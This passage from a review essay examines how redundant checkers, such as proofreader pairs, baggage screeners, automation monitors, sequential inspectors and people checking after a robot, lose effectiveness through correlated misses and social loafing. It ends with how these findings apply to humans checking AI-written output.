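of the errors. For two people who each find 60%, this is 0.16 + 0.24ρ. They drop below the 80% that one careful person would find once ρ exceeds about 0.17.

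Two people's misses can be correlated even if they work separately and never speak, because some errors in a text are harder to find than others. Suppose a text has 50 easy errors and 50 hard ones, and each person finds 80% of the easy errors and 40% of the hard ones, or 60 errors overall. On average, both people miss the same 2 easy errors and 18 hard ones. That is 20 in total, compared with 16 if their misses were independent, and a correlation of only 0.17. The published reviews of *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, a paper on group decisions, describe non-independent errors as "probably the rule rather than the exception", in laboratory experiments as well as in nature.

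Rare signals may make the problem worse. *Collaborative Visual Search* (Enright, 2019) describes a 2007 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had pairs of people screen X-ray images of baggage. When only 2% of the bags contained a target, the pairs missed more targets than the product of their individual miss rates predicted, and did only slightly better than the better searcher alone. Their sensitivity was higher than when half the bags contained a target, but they had become very reluctant to report one. They probably missed more than predicted because people with a strict criterion report only the most conspicuous targets, and the same targets are conspicuous to both searchers.

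Misses can also overlap less than expected by chance. In *Collaboration during visual search*, many of the real pairs said they had split the display and searched half each. Suppose each partner finds 90% of the targets in their own half and 30% of those in the other half. Each finds 60% overall, like the loafers in the earlier example, but only 7% of the targets are missed by both, so the pair finds 93%. Someone who saw only the individual scores might mistake this efficient division of work for loafing.

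### False alarms and the rule for combining reports

Pooling also lets false alarms accumulate. If two people each raise a false alarm on 5% of non-signals, independently, at least one of them will raise a false alarm on 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The table applies several pooling rules to the earlier watch with 40 signals and 1,000 non-signals. Every watcher reports 80% of signals and 5% of non-signals, and all errors are independent.

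| Rule for acting on a report | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Signals missed | False alarms | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One watcher | 80% | 5% | 8 | 50 | 2.49 |
| Either of two | 96% | 9.75% | 1.6 | 98 | 3.05 |
| Both of two | 64% | 0.25% | 14.4 | 2.5 | 3.17 |
| Any of three | 99.2% | 14.3% | 0.3 | 143 | 3.48 |
| At least two of three | 89.6% | 0.7% | 4.2 | 7 | 3.70 |

Adding a second watcher prevents about six misses but adds nearly 50 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. An editor may need only a few seconds to dismiss a proofreader's false alarm, while a false alarm at an airport means that someone has to open a bag. Requiring reports from two out of three watchers produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than using a single watcher, but it takes three people.

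False alarms also affect how two loafers compare with one careful watcher. If each loafer reports 60% of signals and 5% of non-signals, the pair reports 84% of signals and 9.75% of non-signals. The careful watcher would find only 80% of signals at a 5% false-alarm rate. But if he reported doubtful events more readily, until he too raised false alarms on 9.75% of non-signals, he would find about 88% of signals, more than the pair.

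The gap between the pair and the careful watcher is smaller if the loafers stop watching for a quarter of the session. Their false alarms then fall along with their hits, and the pair reports 84% of signals and 7.4% of non-signals. At that false-alarm rate, the careful watcher would find about 85% of signals. The second person adds no clear benefit in either case, although the pair looked better when only hits were compared.

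### What separate lists reveal

Two hypothetical pairs of proofreaders read the same text, which contains 20 errors. In the first pair, each person finds 14 errors, 10 of which they both find. In the second, one person finds 18 and the other finds six of the same 18. Both pairs hand in a merged list of 18 errors.

| | Even pair | Uneven pair |
|---|---|---|
| Errors each reader found | 14 and 14 | 18 and 6 |
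| Errors both readers found | 10 | 6 |
| Length of the merged list | 18 | 18 |
| Errors only one reader found | 4 and 4 | 12 and 0 |
| Estimated total | 19.6 | 18 |
| Estimated number both missed | 1.6 | 0 |
| True number both missed | 2 | 2 |

In the uneven pair, the weaker reader found no errors that the stronger one missed, and if the stronger one had been ill, 14 of the 20 errors would have gone into print. An editor who sees only the merged lists would still treat the pairs as equally good.

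The estimates in the table come from a method in Polya's (1976) *Probabilities in Proofreading*. Suppose a text has *M* misprints, and two readers working separately have probabilities *p* and *q* of noticing any given one. On average, the first reader will find *Mp* misprints, the second will find *Mq*, and *Mpq* will be found by both. Polya treated the actual counts *A*, *B* and *C* as close to these averages. Since (*Mp*)(*Mq*)/(*Mpq*) equals *M*, *M* is about *AB*/*C*, and the number of misprints both readers missed is about (*A* − *C*)(*B* − *C*)/*C*.

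Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* gives a more intuitive version, which uses the errors one reader found to test the other reader. If Anna finds 10 of the 14 errors that Ben found, she has probably found about the same fraction of all the errors.

According to a 1976 editorial quoted in Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, Deming and Chandra Sekhar had obtained the same estimate before Polya, in 1949, and demographers used it to estimate the number of events such as births and deaths. A reader also pointed out that the formula fails when *C* is zero, because it divides by *C*. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) says no rigorous theorem supported Polya's argument, and supplies one.

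The method is unreliable when there are few errors. For the uneven pair it gives a total of 18, which wrongly implies that the pair missed nothing. Even if the two readers' finds were unrelated, so that the weaker reader's six were a random selection from the 20 errors, there would be about a 48% chance that all six were among the stronger reader's 18. With five in common the estimate would have been 21.6, and with four, 27.

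Loafing does not by itself bias the estimate, because the probabilities *p* and *q* cancel out. But careless readers have fewer finds in common, which makes the estimate noisier. The lists can also be used to estimate the share of the errors each reader found. In the even pair, each reader found 10 of the other's 14 errors, or 71%, when the true figure was 70%. In the uneven pair, the weaker reader found six of the other's 18, or 33%, when the true figure was 30%.

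An editor who keeps separate lists can therefore judge proofreaders without planting errors or knowing how many the text contained. Comparing the lists partly supplies the standard that Harkins considered necessary for evaluation, and it gives readers who know about the comparison a reason to stay careful. But each reader's score depends on the partner. The stronger reader in the uneven pair scores 100% because he found every error that his weaker colleague found.

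Polya called independence "an essential assumption", and real proofreading violates it in several ways. The most common is probably that some errors are easier to find than others. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, a document from a volunteer project that digitises old books, notes that Polya's formula then underestimates how many errors remain. If a text has 50 easy errors and 50 hard ones, and two readers each find 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, each finds 60 errors, and they have 40 in common. The formula gives a total of 90. Their merged list has 80 errors, so the editor would expect another 10 in the text, when there are 20.

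Separate lists allow a partial correction. Each reader found 40 easy errors, with 32 in common, so the formula gives an estimated total of 50. Each found 20 hard errors, with eight in common, which also gives 50. An editor could estimate surface and contextual errors separately in this way, since Nihei and colleagues found that people working alone were much better at finding one kind than the other. But this only helps with differences the editor can recognise, and an error that no reader ever notices will not appear on any list.

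Other violations come from the readers' behaviour. Readers who discuss the text or see each other's marks will have more finds in common, which makes the estimate too low, while readers who divide the work between them will have fewer, which makes it too high. False alarms can also inflate the estimate, because two readers seldom make the same ones. If each reader in the even pair had also marked four correct words, the formula would give 18 × 18/10, or 32 errors, so someone has to remove the false alarms first.

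Distributed Proofreaders describe a rule by Ferguson and Hardwick for deciding whether another reading is worth paying for. The rule weighs the cost of one more round against the cost of the misprints likely to remain. Distributed Proofreaders add that it also needs adjusting for misprints that are harder to find.

### How well a group could do

Merging proofreaders' lists discards useful information about how sure each proofreader was. A mark from someone who is almost sure that a word is wrong looks the same as a mark from someone who is only slightly suspicious of it. The proofreaders could do better if they combined their impressions before deciding what to mark.

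*Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group* (Sorkin and Dai, 1994) uses signal detection theory to calculate the best performance a group could achieve, given each member's sensitivity. Suppose *n* equally sensitive people independently judge how much an event resembles a signal, and the group averages their judgments. The average gap between signals and non-signals stays the same, but the random variation around it shrinks by a factor of √*n*. Since *d′* is the gap divided by the variation, the group's *d′* is √*n* times that of one member. When members differ in sensitivity, the ideal group gives more weight to the more sensitive ones, and its *d′* is the square root of the sum of the members' squared *d′* values.

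Two watchers who each have a *d′* of 2.49 would ideally reach 3.52 as a pair. Acting on a report from either person gave them 3.05, so this rule lost nearly half of the possible gain. Under ideal combination, each person could lose about 29% of their sensitivity before the pair did no better than one careful person.

A group that gives everyone equal weight is more vulnerable to a single loafer. Its *d′* is the sum of the members' values divided by √*n*. If one watcher keeps his *d′* of 2.49 and his partner's falls to 1.0, the pair's is 2.47, slightly worse than the first watcher would do alone. Ideal weighting would raise it to 2.68, but only if they knew how much to discount the partner's judgment.

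Correlated impressions limit the sensitivity of any group. If the impressions of every pair of members have a correlation of 0.25, two people together reach 1.26 times one person's sensitivity, compared with 1.41 times if their impressions were uncorrelated. At that correlation, no group can exceed twice one person's sensitivity.

In 2001, Sorkin, Hays and West tried to find out why real groups fall short of the ideal. As Enright describes their experiments, people working alone or in groups of two to seven saw nine gauges on a screen and had to decide whether the readings came from a signal or a non-signal. The groups did better than individuals, but larger groups fell further below the ideal.

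As in rope pulling, the loss could come from members performing worse individually or from how they combine their work. Measuring each member's answers within the group can separate the two. Suppose four people each have a *d′* of 1.0 when working alone, so the ideal for the group is 2.0, but the group reaches only 1.6. If each member's *d′* within the group has fallen to 0.8, then 1.6 is the most the group could have reached, and the members combined their answers perfectly. If each still has a *d′* of 1.0, the whole loss comes from combination.

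Sorkin, Hays and West attributed the shortfall to the members. In their second experiment, each person answered before the discussion, so the researchers could measure individual sensitivity directly. The loss again came from individual judgments, which weakened as groups grew. The researchers interpreted this as reduced effort, but the evidence is stronger that individual sensitivity fell than that reduced effort was the cause, because distraction or lower arousal could also reduce sensitivity in a large group. The individual answers appeared on screen for the group to use, so at least in that experiment people could not leave their opinions out of the result. A feeling that one opinion among seven hardly matters would fit the pattern better.

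Teams can also combine their members' information badly. Sorkin (2002), in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, reports that team members sometimes gave the wrong weight to their sources, depending on how biased, expert or correlated those sources were. In *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule*, groups of five or seven voted on whether a signal was present, and they did best with a simple majority and worse when the rule required more votes. A pair that acts only when both members report a signal uses the strictest possible rule, though it may accept extra misses to avoid false alarms.

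In a 2010 study by Bahrami and colleagues, described by Enright, two people had to say which of two brief displays contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. They answered separately and then settled any disagreement. Pairs who could talk did about as well as equal weighting predicted, even without being told whether they were right. When pairs could exchange only their answers, they did no better than the more sensitive partner alone. Two checkers who hand in lists of marks are in much the same position, since neither can tell the other how sure he was.

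### Searching baggage X-rays together

These studies mostly gave each person a separately generated display, which kept the partners' errors independent. Enright studied the more usual situation, in which two people look at the same thing. In each of her four experiments, 16 pairs of students at Flinders University in Australia searched X-ray images of bags for one of five knives. Each person judged 250 bags alone, and each pair judged another 250 together. They rated whether a knife was present on a scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely no", and a message after every bag showed whether they were right.

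Enright compared the real teams with two predictions. One assumed that the partners' impressions were independent. The other came from mock teams, a kind of nominal pair, which she created by averaging the ratings that two partners had given separately to the same bag. This second prediction therefore reflects any tendency of the partners to miss the same knives. The table uses a version of *d′* that allows signals to vary more than non-signals.

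| Experiment | One person | Mock team | Real team | Prediction for independent partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone in separate rooms, together in one | 1.52 | 1.68 | 1.96 | 2.15 |
| Same room throughout | 1.47 | 1.68 | 1.80 | 2.08 |
| Separate rooms throughout, voice link for teams | 1.52 | 1.68 | 1.87 | 2.15 |
| Same room, each image shown for three seconds | 1.42 | 1.55 | 1.75 | 2.01 |
| All four combined (60 teams) | 1.49 | 1.65 | 1.85 | 2.10 |

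In the mock teams, shared misses removed much of the benefit of a second opinion. An independent second opinion should have raised sensitivity by 0.61, but a second opinion about the same image raised it by only 0.16. Partners' ratings had a correlation of 0.46 when the bag contained a knife and 0.14 when it didn't, so partners agreed mainly because some knives were easier to see than others. If two people each find 60% of the knives, a correlation of 0.46 between their impressions converts to roughly 0.30 between their misses. Together they would find about 77% of the knives, fewer than one person who finds 80%.

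If two people search separately and someone averages their ratings, loafing that reduces each person's sensitivity by about 10% would cancel the whole benefit of having two people. If their ratings were independent, it would take a 29% reduction.

Real teams did better than the mock teams in the combined data, although the difference was not clear in every experiment. Members of real teams may have tried harder because a partner could judge their opinions. They may also have pointed out suspicious objects to each other or searched different parts of the image. Enright ran a further study in which 32 pairs looked for an abnormally shaped "cell" among others. Dividing the display would help less in this task because people had to compare the shapes. Teams again beat individuals, but their advantage over the mock teams was clear only when partners worked side by side, and then only barely. With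 16 pairs in each version, that difference could easily be chance.

The teams kept their advantage when everyone saw each image for three seconds, so extra time does not explain it. Time still affects how worthwhile the advantage is. In the three experiments without a time limit, teams took about 10 seconds per bag and individuals about four, so counting every member's time, a team spent roughly five times as long on each bag.

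Enright's results are not evidence that people won't loaf when they share a search, because the study had two features that prevented loafing in earlier experiments. The partners had to agree on an answer, so each could hear what the other thought, and the feedback gave the team a standard for its performance. The students also found knives often, because 40% of the bags contained one. Screeners who see a target in at most one bag in 50 have far less reason to expect that the next bag will matter, and Wolfe's pairs gained very little from each other when targets were that rare.

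## People monitoring automation together or checking after another inspector

Enright's pairs could discuss each bag before answering, but at work a second checker often has much less contact with the first. Two operators may watch the same automated plant on separate screens, which is called parallel redundancy because both do the job at the same time. In sequential redundancy, one person checks after another, as when a second radiologist reads a mammogram or a second nurse recalculates a drug dose. Both arrangements copy the engineering practice of installing backup components.

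Unlike components, people know that they have a backup, which could make each of them less reliable. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) cites a calculation in which Sagan supposed that each new crew member lowers individual reliability by about 15%. Crews of two or three would then still do better than one person, but larger crews would lose the advantage and eventually do worse. For example, if one person alone catches 90% of failures and each added colleague lowers everyone's hit rate by 15 percentage points, two or three people together would catch about 94%, four would catch 91% and five only 83%.

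The 15% figure was an assumption. Researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin have tried for about 15 years to measure how much less carefully people check when someone else is checking too.

### A control room with one shared job

Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews in a flight simulation were no better than individuals at avoiding errors caused by faulty automation. Loafing could explain this, but the researchers recorded only errors, not how closely each person monitored the system. Both crew members might instead have monitored it carefully but misunderstood the same display.

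The Berlin researchers used a task that let them observe checking. In the version that Cymek and colleagues describe, each participant does three jobs at once on one screen, modelled on the work of a chemical plant operator. The first is to calculate how much of each chemical to order, with ten seconds for each sum. The second is to drain and refill two cooling vessels by opening and closing valves in the right order. The third is to monitor an automated system that diagnoses the state of a reaction chamber and proposes an action, such as lowering the temperature.

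To verify a diagnosis, the participant clicks buttons that reveal the raw readings. Each diagnosis depends on two readings, so a full cross-check takes at least two clicks. If the readings contradict the diagnosis, the participant should switch that chamber to manual control. An ignored chamber disappears after five seconds, and each click adds three seconds.

The computer logs every click, so the researchers can count cross-checks even when the automation makes no mistakes. These counts measure effort more directly than hits or errors, which also depend on how readily a person reports a problem. They are also more precise, because a reliable system rarely fails but makes many diagnoses that people can check.

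However, a click shows only that a participant uncovered a reading, not that they paid attention to it. Participants who skip a check may also be using the time for one of their other jobs, which changes their priorities but doesn't necessarily reduce their total effort.

### Fewer checks with a partner

Two early Berlin experiments, by Domeinski and colleagues in 2007 and Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel in 2013, compared people who believed they were monitoring alone with people who believed a crewmate shared the task. According to Cymek and colleagues, people with a crewmate cross-checked less and were more likely to overlook a failure. Neither experiment compared a pair's combined checks with those of one person. People working alone checked almost everything, so a pair could not have done much better.

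The effect depended on what people expected of their partner and of the researchers. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, a dissertation from Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing (BAM), describes a 2011 study by Marold. Participants who heard that their partner was motivated to do well made less effort than people working alone. Those who heard that their partner might loaf worked harder to compensate. In the 2013 experiment, losses were smaller in the group that expected the researchers to log each person's monitoring and give individual feedback.

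Cymek and colleagues tested whether two people who loaf still check more between them than one person working alone. They randomly assigned 36 participants, nearly all of them students, to work alone or with a partner. Partners sat side by side, separated by a partition, and were told not to talk. Each was solely responsible for their own sums and cooling vessels. For the monitoring, the researchers said that they would evaluate only the team's performance, and that a diagnosis checked correctly by one partner would count for both.

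The session lasted about 48 minutes and included 144 diagnoses, all correct. The last row of the table is calculated from the solo rate and assumes that the partners choose independently which diagnoses to check.

| | Full cross-checks, of 144 | Share of diagnoses checked |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 78% |
| One member of a pair | 85 | 59% |
| The pair together | 125 | 87% |
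| Two people who each check as often as a person alone | 137 | 95% |

Members of pairs made a quarter fewer checks than people working alone. Without that loss, a pair would have checked about 25 more diagnoses than one person. The pairs actually checked 13 more, so loafing removed roughly half the benefit of adding a second person.

Cymek and colleagues go further. They suggest in their abstract that loafing can cancel the benefit completely, because the difference of 13 checks was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.18). Their experiment was too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none. If half of the participants worked in pairs, there were only nine pairs, and the degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis counted each pair's score twice, once for each member.

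The pairs' combined advantage over people working alone was visible in the first eight minutes and then almost vanished. People working alone made slightly more checks as the session went on, perhaps because they became quicker at the other jobs, while members of pairs made slightly fewer. A short test of a new double-checking procedure could therefore make it look better than it will be after an hour.

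People often monitor reliable automation poorly even when they are alone, which researchers call complacency. Both groups in this experiment used the same system, and it never failed, so complacency alone can't explain why people with a partner checked less. The groups differed in whether people had a partner and whether only the team's result counted. Members of pairs did not report less motivation, which agrees with earlier evidence that people seldom admit to making less effort or don't notice it.

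Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments with similar tasks. Participants monitored the automation alone or with a partner. Some of those with a partner knew the researchers would evaluate only the team's performance, while others expected individual feedback after the experiment.

The 25% loss in detection mentioned earlier occurred among people in pairs who did not expect individual feedback. They also each made significantly fewer cross-checks than people working alone, and together they performed no better than one person. Those who expected feedback each made about as many cross-checks and found about as many failures as people working alone, and their pairs outperformed individuals.

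If partners miss failures independently, then by the earlier calculation a loss of that size cancels a pair's advantage only when a person alone finds nearly 90% of failures. The solo workers may have done that well, or partners may have tended to skip the same checks, perhaps when the other jobs became demanding for both. Teams may also have had a small advantage that the experiments could not detect.

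Partners who expected feedback were still duplicating each other's work, and one partner's success could still have made up for the other's failure. If dispensability were enough to cause loafing, they should have loafed too, and so should Harkins and Petty's identifiable watchers. But someone who expects feedback knows both that the researchers can judge his work and that he'll learn his own score, and the design does not separate these two reasons for trying harder.

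A workplace supervisor could give similar feedback from a log of cross-checks, without knowing how many failures everyone had missed. But this feedback would tempt operators to click on readings without studying them, so the supervisor would need to occasionally test whether they notice a wrong reading.

### Knowing what the first checker found

When people check one after another, each has a different excuse for carelessness. The first checker can hope that the second will catch whatever he misses, and the second can assume that the first has already caught everything. Researchers call the procedure nonblinded if the second checker can see the first one's results and blinded if he can't.

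Cymek and Manzey tested both procedures in two experiments published in 2022. Participants again did three tasks at once, one of which was checking the quality of chemical products, either alone or as the first or second member of a team. The second person did not receive the first one's ratings in the blinded experiment but did in the nonblinded one, where the first person was almost always right.

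*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports that in the blinded experiment, people in both positions checked as carefully as people working alone. In the nonblinded experiment, first checkers also kept up their effort, but second checkers verified far less than people working alone and found fewer of the defects. The second checkers did not put more effort into the job that only they were responsible for, which is evidence against the idea that they had sensibly moved their effort to where it was more useful.

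The second checkers became less careful as they learned how reliable their partner was, but in both experiments a pair still found more defects than one person. An employer who cares only about how many defects get through would therefore benefit even from a nonblinded double check, though less than if both checkers were careful.

It is unclear why knowing about a partner reduced checking in the control room but not in the blinded quality check. In both cases, people had other work to do and could not see what their partner had found. The control-room operators may have checked less because they were already backing up an automated system, which made each partner a third safeguard rather than a second. The rule that either partner's check counted for both may also have made it unusually obvious that they did not need to duplicate checks. An experimenter could investigate the difference by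 keeping the task and instructions the same and varying only whether partners worked at the same time or in turn.

The first checker's reliability also mattered in an experiment Conte and Jacobs published in 1997, in which students looked for 12 errors in transcripts. Bertović reports that the students worked alone or as part of a checking system with a fellow student, a faculty member, a computer, or both a student and a faculty member. Students who believed they were working with a highly reliable system made more errors than those who worked alone or with a less reliable one. Students loafed less when their own work was identifiable. A second check may therefore be least effective when it follows an experienced colleague whose work seldom needs correcting, even though an employer expects it to work best there.

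### Inspecting images for hidden flaws

Non-destructive testing means examining a component for hidden flaws without damaging it, for instance with ultrasound. Bertović explains that a German nuclear safety standard requires the plant owner and an authorised inspector to perform and evaluate manual ultrasonic tests independently, but inspectors in this small profession often know each other and may know the results of earlier inspections. Practitioners from the chemical industry told her that a supervisor usually checks only after someone has found a defect, and often looks only at the reporting sheet. Such a check can reveal a false alarm but not a flaw the first inspector missed.

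Bertović ran what she describes as the first study of human redundancy in this field. Her participants, mostly trainees, looked for flaws in 20 real ultrasonic images of a copper canister for spent nuclear fuel. The images contained 37 indications, or patches of signal strong enough to report, and participants also had to measure the size of each.

In her first experiment, 29 people did the task twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing a partner would do the same task after them. They did equally well both times. On average they missed only one of the 37 indications, so careless searching would have affected the detection score noticeably only if it was severe. Sizing errors were more common, which left more room for a difference. People measured five indications wrongly when they thought they were alone and six when they expected a partner, but this difference was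 not significant either.

Bertović also kept everyone anonymous on both occasions, because inspectors in an earlier study had worked unnaturally slowly when they feared that their superiors would judge them. Anonymity removed one of the main differences between working alone and working in a team. If people loaf because nobody can evaluate them individually, the participants had as much reason to loaf alone as in a team. Expecting a second inspection did not reduce accuracy on this easy detection task, but it might have reduced it if inspectors had been held accountable for the work they did alone.

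In the second experiment, 55 people checked a report that supposedly came from another inspector. Some heard that he had years of experience with ultrasonic testing, and others heard nothing about him. Bertović expected those who thought he was experienced to overlook more of his mistakes, but the two groups did not differ.

The first inspector's mistakes probably made the manipulation fail. Bertović had planned to include nine but later found that the reports contained 13: three missing indications, eight wrong sizes and two false alarms. Participants rated their own performance above the supposed expert's. Cymek gives the first inspector's detection rate as 66%, while Bertović puts it at about 92% and says that roughly a third of his work contained errors. By either figure, a careful checker would soon have noticed that he was unreliable.

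The final results had fewer misses and false alarms than the first inspector's report. Bertović interprets this as compensation for a weak partner, but the comparison does not establish that, because a checker who starts with a list of 34 correct indications can improve it by adding just one more or by deleting an obvious false alarm. Bertović acknowledges that she had no control group. To measure compensation, she would have needed some participants to check the same images after a first inspector who made hardly any mistakes, with several identical errors in both reports.

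### A double check without other work

Competing tasks might have caused much of the loafing in the multitasking experiments. In 2024 Cymek tested this with a single task modelled on mammography. Participants searched 320 noisy images for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. A tenth of the images contained a target. The images were blurred, and participants used the mouse to move a small window that sharpened one area at a time. This let Cymek measure how much of each image they searched and for how long. A coloured frame warned them when they were taking too long.

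In the blinded experiment, 60 people worked alone or as the first or second member of a pair. Everyone in a pair knew that only the team's performance would count. Position made no significant difference to the time people spent, the area they searched or the targets they found. Pairs together found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone, but they raised nearly twice as many false alarms (3.0 against 1.6 over the session).

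Cymek notes that the pairs did slightly better than two independent solo workers, who should have found about 65% of the targets. But members of pairs happened to find more targets individually than the solo workers did, and two independent people with their hit rates would have found about 73%. The pairs' small advantage therefore does not mean that partners complemented each other.

The nonblinded experiment had 57 participants. Second inspectors saw marks they believed came from their partner. In fact, Cymek had placed a correct mark on every target in the first three quarters of the session and no marks in the last quarter, which contained nine targets.

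| | Seconds per image | Targets found in the last quarter, of 9 | False alarms in the whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| First inspector | 8.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Second inspector | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. The comparison with solo workers is the relevant one for loafing, because part of the difference between first and second inspectors may be due to first inspectors taking extra care, knowing that a colleague would see their marks.

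Second inspectors also made significantly fewer false alarms than either of the other groups. Cymek suggests that they required more evidence before marking something. They may also have learned from their partner's marks what a real target looked like, which would have improved their discrimination. The hits and false alarms in the table can't distinguish between these explanations, because the hits come from the last quarter of the session and the false alarms from the whole session. Second inspectors also had good reason not to add marks, because for most of the session they had no unmarked targets left to find.

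The sudden disappearance of the marks may also have weakened the test. In the last quarter, second inspectors searched an area as large as before or slightly larger, while the other groups searched less. Cymek attributes this to the second inspectors noticing their partner's misses. A partner who suddenly finds nothing is easier to notice than one who misses an occasional target. The experiment therefore does not show that second inspectors stay careful when a reliable colleague makes a rare mistake.

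Cymek tentatively concludes that people loaf less on a double check when they have no other work to do. This is plausible, but her letter search also differed from the quality-control task in other ways, such as its time pressure and the marks that showed exactly where each target was. A direct test would give all participants the same images and only half the participants a second job.

### Circuit boards that a robot has already checked

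Several of these experiments suggest that people check less after a reliable partner, even if the partner isn't human. In a 2020 study by Onnasch and Panayotidis, participants worked alone, with another person or with a robot to fill gift bags with cotton balls. They filled the same number of bags in every condition, but those working with the robot tended to report the least effort.

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 participants look for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards, using a movable window like the one in the letter search. The images contained 96 defects, divided equally among four blocks. Participants working alone saw unmarked images, while those working with the robot, an industrial arm named Panda, saw red marks on the defects it had supposedly found and had to look for any it had missed.

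Panda only appeared to photograph and inspect the boards. The researchers had prepared its marks in advance, marking every defect in the first three blocks but leaving five of the 24 defects in the last block unmarked. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and people working after the robot found 3.3.

The groups did not differ significantly in how they searched. Participants in both groups uncovered about 90% of each image on average, and their time per image fell from roughly 19 seconds to 11 with practice. They also gave similar ratings of their effort, performance and responsibility.

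The researchers suggest that people working with the robot kept moving the window over the boards but paid less attention to what it revealed. They compare this with an experiment in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), in which some people opened the information they needed to detect an automated aid's error but missed the error and could not say afterwards what the information had been. In a 2007 study by Sarter and colleagues, most pilots looked at the display showing the active autopilot mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for that stage of the flight.

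Looking without paying close attention would explain why search time and area stayed the same while detection fell. It also shows a weakness in using cross-checks to measure effort, since both groups would have appeared to work equally hard in a log of clicks. But the only evidence for reduced attention in the robot experiment is the lower detection score, because the researchers didn't measure attention separately. They propose recording brain activity in future studies. A simpler method would be to blank the screen occasionally and ask participants what they had just uncovered.

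The difference in detection, 0.9 defects with a margin of error of about 0.8, is also uncertain. The researchers report a *p* value of 0.029, which appears to come from a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Participants also chose between two studies, one with a name about collaboration with robots and the other with a name about visual inspection. People who volunteer to work with a robot may trust robots more than others do, or may be less interested in a tedious search.

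People working after the robot probably differed widely in how many of the five unmarked defects they found. The standard deviation of their scores was 1.6, but it would have been about 1.1 if everyone had had the same chance of finding each defect. Some of them must have searched about as well as people working alone, while others missed most of the defects.

Even so, a person working after the robot would have let fewer defects through than a person working alone. People working alone found about 80% of the 96 defects and missed about 19. The supposed robot's marks covered 91 of them. Someone who accepted all the marks and found 3.3 of the other five defects would miss 1.7, while someone who stayed as alert as the solo workers would miss 0.8. The loss of attention roughly doubled the number of missed defects, but that number was still small because the supposed robot was so accurate.

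### Loafing or trust in a reliable machine

Unlike people working alone, people working after the robot shared the result with it and had seen it mark every defect on 240 boards. Sharing the result could cause loafing, because their own effort mattered less and nobody seemed likely to judge it. The robot's record could instead have led them to believe that no defects were left to find, and they might have believed this even if they alone had been responsible for the final result.

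Trust can be one cause of loafing, because a reliable partner makes a person's own effort seem dispensable. The two explanations still make different predictions about a person who will be judged only on the defects the robot missed. He has no reason to loaf, since he can't benefit from the robot's success, but he may still search inattentively if he trusts the robot completely.

The missing control condition would therefore show people the same robot marks but score each person individually on the unmarked defects and tell them this beforehand. A full design would also include people who share a team score with the robot but cannot see its marks. The table gives the result each explanation predicts on its own.

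| | If trust causes the misses | If loafing causes the misses |
|---|---|---|
| Individual score, no marks | Few missed | Few missed |
| Individual score, marks visible | More missed | Few missed |
| Team score, no marks | Few missed | More missed |
| Team score, marks visible | More missed | More missed |

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch compared only conditions like those in the first and last rows, where both explanations predict the same results. In a third possible outcome, people miss more only when they have a team score and can also see the marks. They would then be loafing because they had learned how little the robot left for them to do. Cymek and Manzey's quality-control experiments resemble this pattern, since the second checkers became less careful only when they could see a reliable partner's ratings. But both experiments used teams, so they can't show whether an individual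 score would have kept the second checkers careful.

The rarity of unmarked defects could also explain the result, without trust or loafing. People tend to miss targets that seldom appear, and those working after the robot came across no unmarked defects in the first three blocks. People working alone found about 19 in each block, which gave them regular practice at spotting defects for themselves. To test this explanation, an experimenter could have people inspect unmarked boards alone, with no defects until the last block. If they also found only about 3.3 of the five, the misses could be explained without the robot or the shared result.

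On balance, the robot experiment is better evidence that people detect fewer errors when they check after a reliable inspector than it is of social loafing. Pilots and solo users of automated aids can look at a problem without noticing it even when no partner shares their score, and sharing a score did not reduce checking in the blinded experiments. The control-room studies are much stronger evidence of loafing, because people with and without a partner monitored equally reliable automation and the prospect of individual feedback restored their checking.

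## How far the findings apply to checking AI output

Two analysts who read the same AI-written report and merge their corrections are in much the same position as Harkins and Petty's anonymous watchers of a shared quadrant. Someone who checks the report alone may instead be careless because he trusts the AI too much, which researchers call overreliance. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues blur the difference between overreliance and social loafing in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, where they use "algorithmic loafing" for mindless adherence to a machine's recommendations. The difference matters to an employer because a second human checker may catch what an overreliant colleague misses, but also makes social loafing possible.

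People checking AI output can make less effort even without a human partner. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. The same people gave the predictions too little weight, so they weren't simply copying the AI. To demonstrate social loafing, a study therefore has to show that people check the same AI output less carefully with a human partner than alone.

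### Seven conditions

The table compares the laboratory tasks with checking AI-written text, code or analysis. Its last column gives the expected effect on loafing, based on existing evidence.

| Condition | Laboratory tasks | Checking AI output | Predicted loafing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | From no errors in a session to a target in 40% of items | Varies with the task and the system | More if errors are rare |
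| True number of errors | Known to the experimenter | Usually unknown to everyone | More |
| Appearance of errors | Mostly visible faults or wrong readings | Often fluent and plausible | Neither |
| Expertise | Mostly students | From novices to specialists | Less for the abler checker, more for his partner |
| Stakes | Low | From trivial to serious | Less if stakes are high |
| Duration | Usually one session | Often short jobs, repeated for months | Neither in a short job, more in a long shift |
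| Separate records | Chosen by the experimenter | Often a name, seldom a record of misses | Less only if someone can assess the record |

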